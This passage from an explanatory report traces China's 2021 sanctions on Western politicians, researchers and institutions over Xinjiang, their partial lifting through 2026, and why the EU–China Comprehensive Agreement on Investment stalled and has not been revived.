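The Europeans replied that the two sets of sanctions were not equivalent. Bütikofer wrote in the European Parliament's *Chair's statement of 23 March 2021 on EU sanctions* (2021) that the EU was punishing human rights violations while China was punishing criticism of them. Raab made the same point for Britain in FCDO's *China's sanctions on UK citizens* (2021), and added that China could credibly rebut the claims of abuse by giving the UN human rights chief full access to Xinjiang. The Macau Daily Times reported that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, called China's sanctions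 an attack on "transparency and freedom of expression".

The lists largely support this. Apart from the Political and Security Committee, China sanctioned people and bodies that had investigated or condemned the repression, or belonged to groups that had. It did not list the foreign ministers who had approved the Western sanctions, perhaps because it would have to keep dealing with them, whereas it did not need to deal with a backbench MP or a scholar.

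### Legislators and researchers

China's sanctions had their clearest institutional effect on the European Parliament. According to its *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*, Parliament halted all official dialogue with China. It also refused to consider the investment agreement while the sanctions lasted. Bütikofer had said the day after the listings that his delegation could not return to normal until China withdrew them. However, the two legislatures had last held a formal meeting in 2018, so the sanctions explain only part of the gap.

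China's choice of targets was probably a mistake. MERICS, itself on the list, judged at the time that Beijing especially wanted to avoid a united European stance in cooperation with the United States or Japan. Yet the five sanctioned MEPs came from what Bütikofer called the four biggest democratic groups in the Parliament, so China had given rival parties a shared grievance. By also listing a subcommittee, it had made the dispute about the Parliament as an institution as well as a few outspoken members.

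There is little sign that the sanctions silenced the politicians. Chong called his a "badge of honor", according to VOA (2021), and in 2026 he said that he and his colleagues would not change how they raised human rights, whether or not China lifted the sanctions. This is unsurprising, since a politician can campaign on Xinjiang without going there, and being on a Chinese blacklist may even help politically at home.

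Scholars have more to lose, because an entry ban ends fieldwork, archive visits and face-to-face interviews, and the bar on dealings with Chinese institutions makes joint projects difficult even from abroad. The directors of European research institutes protested against the sanctions on their colleagues. The institutes continued their work, and the Swedish centre that Jerdén headed published Bohman and colleagues' study of Chinese sanctions.

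The effect on researchers whom China did not sanction is harder to know. Researchers who need Chinese visas have a reason to choose safer subjects, but those who do rarely disclose it. A fall in fieldwork after March 2021 would be weak evidence of the sanctions' effect, because China had made research in Xinjiang very difficult well before then and the pandemic had closed its borders to most visitors.

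Some people on the Chinese side seem to have had second thoughts about sanctioning MERICS. According to Lo, in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'*, an unofficial delegation that included a former ambassador met the institute during a visit to Europe, and the talks are understood to have covered a retreat from the sanctions. The visit coincided with news that the EU would extend its own sanctions, and nothing came of the talks.

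### The removals in the EU

China began trying to restore contact with the European Parliament in September 2024. After several months of meetings, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, announced on 30 April 2025 that China had lifted its sanctions on all members, their families and the Parliament's committees. This included the Subcommittee on Human Rights and the four sanctioned MEPs who still had seats: Gahler, Glucksmann, Kyuchyuk and Lexmann.

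Bütikofer left the Parliament in 2024. In *Beijing lifts sanctions against four MEPs*, Agence Europe expected him to stay under sanctions, along with the academics and civil society organisations. Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) reported that critics objected to this outcome and faulted the Parliament's leaders for a lack of transparency.

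China then lifted its sanctions on Reinhard Bütikofer in July 2025, a week before an EU–China summit in Beijing. Fakti's *China lifts sanctions against German politician* (2025), relaying the German news agency DPA, attributes this news to EU representatives. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it only indirectly. Asked about Bütikofer, its spokesman said that China and the European Parliament had decided to "simultaneously and comprehensively lift the restrictions on mutual exchanges", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM confirms restriction removal on former EU lawmaker Reinhard Buetikofer* (2025).

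The Parliament's delegation gave a different account in October 2025, saying that China had lifted the restrictions "unilaterally" and that the EU's human rights sanctions remained in place (European Parliament, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the Parliament agreed only to resume meetings in return. China did not get any Xinjiang official removed from the EU's sanctions list, and the EU renewed all its listings in December 2026.

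The two legislatures resumed their meetings, first in Brussels in October 2025 and then in Beijing on 28 May 2026, on the delegation's first visit to China since 2018. The Europeans raised the case of Ilham Tohti, an imprisoned Uyghur scholar, at both meetings. None of the four MEPs whom China had just taken off its sanctions list was among the twelve due to travel, so the visit did not test whether China would let them in.

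Among the national politicians, Sjoerdsma's position changed most. He became Dutch trade minister in February 2026 while still on the list. Xu's *Un-sanctioned* reports that in April an unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that Beijing had quietly removed him. He left for Beijing and Shanghai on 6 July with representatives of 17 companies, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister Sjoerdsma heads to China to strengthen trade relations* (2026). China thus let him in once he held an office it needed to deal with. The trip fits the report of his removal but does not prove it, because China has let listed politicians and academics in for official visits before.

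Cogolati said in April 2025 that he was still under sanctions, according to The Brussels Times' *China lifts sanctions against European Parliament members*. No removal is publicly known for him, Šakalienė, Zenz, Jerdén, MERICS, the Alliance of Democracies Foundation or the Political and Security Committee, which belongs to the Council and so fell outside the deal with the Parliament. In October 2025 the Parliament's delegation was still asking for the "full lifting of remaining restrictions" on European citizens and organisations. The people and bodies listed here were therefore probably still under sanctions in December 2026, although China publishes so little about removals that one could have gone unannounced.

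### Britain

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, raised the sanctions with Xi Jinping in Beijing on 29 January 2026. According to RTÉ's *China lifts sanctions on UK politicians* (2026), he said afterwards that the restrictions "no longer apply" and that Xi had told him this meant all parliamentarians were welcome. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries had agreed in principle to resume normal exchanges between their legislatures.

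RTÉ counts five MPs and two peers as beneficiaries, but one of the seven, Loughton, had already left Parliament. It is unclear from Starmer's account whether Xi's assurance covers Loughton. The assurance did not extend to Smith Finley or Nice, who have never been parliamentarians, or to the four British organisations. Two of those organisations, the China Research Group and the Conservative Party Human Rights Commission, are made up largely of politicians, so China may now largely ignore its sanctions on them.

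The seven had said in advance that they would rather stay under sanctions indefinitely than have their status used as "a bargaining chip" to justify lifting British sanctions on officials in Xinjiang. That did not happen. AJ Bell's *Chinese sanctions on UK MPs and peers lifted after Starmer-Xi talks* reported an understanding that Britain would keep its measures, and Chen Mingguo was still on the British list in April. Starmer presented the result as proof that engagement works. It did work for the parliamentarians, but China also benefited, since it removed a standing complaint by giving up only a ban on people who mostly had no plans to visit.

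### Canada and the United States

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, visited Beijing two weeks before Starmer and also met Zhao Leji, the head of China's legislature, according to a joint statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), but he returned without a similar announcement. In the Conservative Party of Canada's *Statement from Conservative Shadow Minister for Foreign Affairs*, issued in the week of the British removals, Chong said he expected the same for Canada. He argued that parliamentary exchanges could not take place while China had sanctions on Canadian MPs or committees, and that Canada should keep its own sanctions on Chinese officials regardless.

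Relations have continued to improve. Wang Yi visited Ottawa in May 2026, the first Chinese foreign minister to do so in a decade, and said that exchanges in all fields had been "fully restored", according to ARY News' *China's top diplomat says Canada ties 'fully restored'* (2026). But China is not publicly known to have lifted its sanctions on Chong or the subcommittee. If the sanctions on the subcommittee still stand, they formally forbid one of the exchanges that Wang described as restored.

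The American targets have attracted less attention. China is not publicly known to have lifted its sanctions on Manchin or Perkins either, and in March 2021 it said its earlier sanctions on Americans over Xinjiang would stay in force.

China still bans foreign politicians. Robertson (2026) reports in *MPs plan official Taiwan visit as Beijing blasts 'hurtful' trips* that China barred New Zealand lawmakers in June 2026 over a trip to Taiwan, while its envoy in Canada was calling such visits "hurtful". A group of Canadian MPs still planned to go to Taiwan that autumn.

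## Why did the EU–China investment agreement stall, and could it return?

The Comprehensive Agreement on Investment (CAI) stalled because the European Parliament refused in May 2021 to consider it until China lifted its counter-sanctions. The EU and China had concluded the agreement in principle on 30 December 2020, less than three months before the Xinjiang sanctions, but they never signed it. Neither side has formally cancelled it. China lifted its sanctions on the Parliament in April 2025, but by then the European Commission, which negotiates for the EU, no longer wanted the agreement. A few politicians would like to reuse parts of it, but the 2020 text is unlikely to return unchanged.

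### What the agreement would have done

The EU mainly wanted to make it easier for European companies to invest in China. They had invested more than €140 billion there over 20 years, according to the European Commission's *Key elements of the EU-China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment* (2020), an amount the Commission considered modest for an economy of China's size. Chinese rules kept foreigners out of some industries and made them take a local partner in others, while the EU's market was already largely open. China therefore made most of the new commitments. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, called the agreement an "asymmetric deal", according to EU Reporter's *EU-China investment deal stalls*.

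China agreed to further open industries including electric vehicles, cloud computing, finance and health care, DW's *EU-China investment deal done and dusted* (2020) reported. A European hospital company, for example, could have owned a private hospital in Shanghai without a Chinese partner. A cloud company would have gained less because China would have lifted its ban on foreign investors but capped their stake at 50 percent.

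Other rules covered how China treats foreign companies once they are there. State-owned firms would have had to buy and sell on commercial grounds and without discriminating against European investors. The agreement would have barred Chinese authorities from making a company hand over technology as a condition of investing. Its subsidy rules were weaker. China would have had to disclose its subsidies to service industries and discuss any that harmed European investors, but it could have kept paying them.

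The negotiators left out investment protection, such as rules on expropriation. They gave themselves two years after signature to try to agree on it, according to the Commission's press release *EU and China reach agreement in principle on investment*. Until then, the older treaties between China and individual EU countries would have stayed in force.

The labour section caused the most argument. The text reproduced in *The Labor Provisions in the EU-China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment* (2021) preserves each side's right to set its own level of labour protection. It also commits both sides to "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify two forced labour conventions, numbers 29 and 105, of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. China had ratified neither. The commitment had no deadline, and China could have kept it for years without ratifying either convention.

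The labour commitments were also hard to enforce. If China broke a promise on market access, the EU could have taken it to arbitration and eventually suspended some of its own obligations. In a labour dispute, a panel of experts could only have published its findings. The commitments were legally binding, as Hu (2021) argued in *The EU-China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment*, but China would have faced no penalty for breaking them.

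### From the first talks to the freeze

The EU and China launched the negotiations at their summit in November 2013 and held 35 rounds, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EU and China reached the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment* (2021). In April 2019 they set a deadline of the end of 2020. Germany held the EU presidency in the second half of that year, and Chancellor Angela Merkel pushed for a result. The two sides met the deadline on 30 December, in an exchange with Xi Jinping that also included Merkel and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, according to the EU's summary *EU-China Leaders' meeting*.

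Lawyers still had to check the text, and translators had to translate it into the EU's languages. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament then had to approve it. The Parliament can accept or reject such an agreement but cannot amend it. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2021) understood that the EU was aiming to sign in the first half of 2022, when France would hold the Council presidency.

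On 22 March 2021 China sanctioned five members of the European Parliament, whose consent the agreement needed, and one of the Parliament's subcommittees. On 4 May Dombrovskis said the Commission had suspended its political efforts to promote the agreement because the sanctions had made ratification unlikely for the time being. Some news outlets took this to mean that the EU had suspended the agreement itself. The next day he said technical work to prepare for ratification was continuing. Nicolas Chapuis, the EU's ambassador in Beijing, called the situation "less dramatic than people seem to think", according to Levant News.

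On 20 May the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Chinese countersanctions on EU entities and MEPs and MPs* (2021) by 599 votes to 30, with 58 abstentions. In it, MEPs said that any consideration of the agreement "has justifiably been frozen because of the Chinese sanctions in place". They demanded that China lift the sanctions before they would deal with the agreement, "without prejudice to the final outcome". Lifting the sanctions could therefore restart the Parliament's consideration of the agreement, but MEPs did not promise to approve it.

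MEPs' condition for ratification concerned only China's sanctions on Europeans, and they did not require China to close the camps in Xinjiang. They did tell the Commission to use the agreement as leverage on human rights, and said they would take the situation in China, including Hong Kong, into account when they voted. They also justified the freeze on the grounds that the sanctions stopped the human rights subcommittee from working with Chinese experts, which made it harder to examine the agreement properly.

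The agreement cannot enter into force without the Parliament's consent, so the refusal was enough to stop it. But the resolution did not cancel the agreement, and it does not bind the Commission or the member states.

### Would it have failed anyway?

The order of events suggests that China's counter-sanctions stopped the agreement in 2021. Critics had been attacking the labour section since January, but the Commission kept preparing for ratification. It stopped promoting the agreement only after China sanctioned MEPs, and it gave those sanctions as its reason. The Parliament gave the same reason two weeks later.

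The 599 votes for the freeze don't measure opposition to the agreement itself, because MEPs who wanted the agreement could still vote for the freeze out of solidarity with sanctioned colleagues. Nobody knows how many of the 599 would have approved the agreement if China had not sanctioned MEPs.

The European Parliament condemned forced labour in Xinjiang in a resolution on 17 December 2020, two weeks before the deal. On 21 January 2021, in a resolution on Hong Kong, it criticised the Commission for rushing to an agreement while grave abuses continued. Trade unions also objected, and Amnesty International doubted that China would allow independent unions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-EU investment deal*.

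The timing also annoyed people who wanted Europe and the United States to deal with China together. In the week before Christmas 2020, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's choice for national security adviser, said publicly that the incoming administration would welcome early consultations with Europe about China's economic practices. The EU concluded the agreement three weeks before Biden took office. In the May resolution, MEPs asked for closer coordination with Washington but did not make it a condition for ratification.

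Later events would have made approval harder. In December 2021 China blocked imports from Lithuania after the country let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. In February 2022 Xi and Vladimir Putin declared a friendship with "no limits", and Russia invaded Ukraine less than three weeks later. If the EU had signed in the first half of 2022 as planned, MEPs would probably have voted after the invasion, when many of them saw China as Russia's most important backer.

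There is still a good case that the agreement would have passed. The Parliament rarely refuses consent to a trade agreement, and its 2012 rejection of the anti-counterfeiting treaty ACTA is a well-known exception. European companies had wanted better access to China for years. By voting no, MEPs would have denied them that access while leaving the EU's market as open to Chinese investors as before.

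Before the sanctions, the Commission's chief negotiator, Maria Martin-Prat, also defended the agreement's labour section, and one of her colleagues argued that China would find it "increasingly difficult as time passes" to claim that it was working towards ratifying the forced-labour conventions if it took no steps, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU-China investment treaty*. China ratified both conventions in August 2022, although the agreement was not in force. Supporters of the agreement could have cited this in its defence, but ratification does not show that forced labour in Xinjiang has stopped.

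On this evidence, the agreement had a fair chance of passing if Parliament voted before Russia invaded Ukraine and a poor chance afterwards, and the planned timetable made a vote after the invasion more likely. The counter-sanctions therefore stopped an agreement that might well have failed a year or so later. China could have improved the agreement's chances by sanctioning only people outside the Parliament. Many MEPs would still have objected, but they would have had less reason to refuse to discuss the text.

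### Why lifting the sanctions did not restart it

Beijing hoped that lifting its sanctions on the Parliament in April 2025 would unfreeze the agreement, according to Bermingham's *China lifts sanctions on EU lawmakers amid transatlantic strains caused by Trump*. It is not clear that this met the Parliament's condition. The May 2021 resolution covered researchers, think tanks and national politicians as well as MEPs, and did not specify whose sanctions had to be lifted. A later report on China strategy narrowed the demand to the sanctions on MEPs and EU institutions, according to *The new EU-China strategy, adopted by the European Parliament*, on the website of the Romanian MEP Iuliu Winkler. Even that narrower demand may not have been met, because the Council's Political and Security Committee was still under sanctions.

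The bigger obstacle was that the Council had not sent the agreement to the Parliament, which could not vote on it until then, and the Commission was not trying to reach that stage. In May 2025 Marjut Hannonen, head of trade at the EU's delegation in Beijing, said that the EU had "no intention" of reviving the agreement and wanted progress on existing problems instead, as Sim reported in the South China Morning Post.

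Few people outside the Commission expected a revival either. Noah Barkin and Varg Folkman, analysts interviewed in DW's *China lifts sanctions on MEPs in EU 'charm offensive'* (2025), saw no real prospect of one, and Folkman said China's closeness to Moscow was one of the limits on any wider rapprochement. Miriam Lexmann, one of the MEPs China had sanctioned, hoped the agreement was "dead forever". Hu, by then at a Chinese think tank that some see as close to Beijing, had argued for giving the agreement a second chance but expected the lifting of sanctions to have little effect.

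The agreement has also lost much of its value to Europe because China has since opened some of the same industries without it. China ended the limit on foreign ownership of passenger-car makers in 2022 and removed its last formal restrictions on foreign investment in manufacturing in 2024. That year it also began to allow wholly foreign-owned hospitals in Shanghai and several other cities. A treaty would still make these changes harder to reverse, but European companies would gain less new access than they would have in 2020.

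Over the same period, the EU adopted four laws that MEPs had called for in the May 2021 resolution, covering foreign subsidies, public procurement, economic coercion and goods made with forced labour. The EU can use these laws without China's agreement. Under the subsidy law, for instance, the Commission can investigate a Chinese company's state support when that company buys a European rival, whereas under the CAI it would mostly have received information and held talks.

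The main economic dispute has also changed. European governments now worry most about cheap Chinese exports and China's controls on rare earths, which an investment agreement would do little to solve. Sabine Weyand, then the Commission's top trade official, told MEPs in May 2026 that the CAI came "from another time and for another China". Bermingham's *China-EU investment deal should stay in ‘deep freezer’, outgoing trade chief warns* reports that she repeated former commissioner Margrethe Vestager's line about not serving food that has been in the deep freezer for a long time. Weyand was about to leave her post, but the Commission is not publicly known to have changed its position since.

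EU governments disagree about what should replace the agreement. China has proposed talks on a free-trade agreement, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz welcomed the idea in April 2026. Finnish Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen said that China's ties with Russia would be a "disqualifying factor". In May, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, France and Lithuania asked the Commission for faster and broader protection against Chinese overcapacity, according to China Briefing's *EU-China Relations After the 2024 European Elections* (2026).

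### The talks of late 2026

On 8 and 9 October 2026, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met in Beijing and agreed on 16 points. Global Times' *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* (2026) lists easier licensing of rare earths, a technical dialogue on the EU's foreign-subsidy law and an understanding on hybrid cars, which the EU described as a deal to halve China's hybrid exports to Europe. On investment, the two sides promised only to explore cooperation, and the published points do not mention the CAI.

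The meeting lowered the risk of a trade war but could also weaken support for a tougher line, according to Euronews' *EU-China trade deal raises fears Brussels will go soft on Beijing* (2026). The Parliament had just called for such a line. According to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts China's economic power as ties hit critical point over Ukraine* (2026), it adopted a recommendation on 7 October by 454 votes to 86, with 110 abstentions, declaring relations at a "critical point" because of China's economic practices and its position on the war in Ukraine.

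Two weeks later, on 21 October, Bernd Lange, the German Social Democrat who chairs the Parliament's trade committee, called for "a more comprehensive agreement" with China instead of industry-by-industry talks, according to EconoTimes' *Lange Calls for a Wider EU-China Trade Deal Including Investment* (2026). He said the CAI might be worth revisiting, especially its investment provisions, and that a future deal should also cover China's export controls, according to the Shanghai news site Guancha. He had already said he hoped for a comprehensive agreement by March 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Recent EU-China talks were a 'good starting point', MEP Lange says* (2026).

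Lange did not clearly ask the EU to ratify the 2020 text, and many observers think the two sides would have to renegotiate it. The wider agreement he suggested would take even more work, because the member states would first have to give the Commission a mandate to negotiate on trade as well as investment. March 2027 looks far too early for that, since the CAI alone took seven years to negotiate.

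Lange then led 12 MEPs to China from 27 to 29 October, the trade committee's first visit since 2018 (Chi, 2026, *MEPs visit China amid EU's mixed trade signals*). In Beijing they met Li Hongzhong, a senior member of China's legislature, and Lange spoke of "stable and balanced growth" in trade, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese legislator meets European Parliament trade committee delegation* (2026). Euronews' *MEPs tell China* (2026) reported a blunter message, that Chinese exports are hurting European industry. Neither side announced any step towards reviving the CAI.

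In November MEPs again called for a broader approach than piecemeal deals, but this time they stressed defence. They wanted the Commission to ease the regulatory burden on European companies and use "horizontal" trade measures, which cover many industries at once (Euronews, *EU must move beyond piecemeal trade deals with China, MEPs warn*, 2026). Four days later, Euronews' *Brussels opens new front in trade battle with China* (2026) reported a new EU investigation into Chinese imports. EU leaders had also authorised the Commission to prepare import quotas to protect the chemical and machinery industries. If China wants to avoid such quotas, it may have reason to offer better investment terms, and some of the CAI's provisions could then return in a new agreement. The two trade chiefs plan to speak by video in January and meet again in March 2027.
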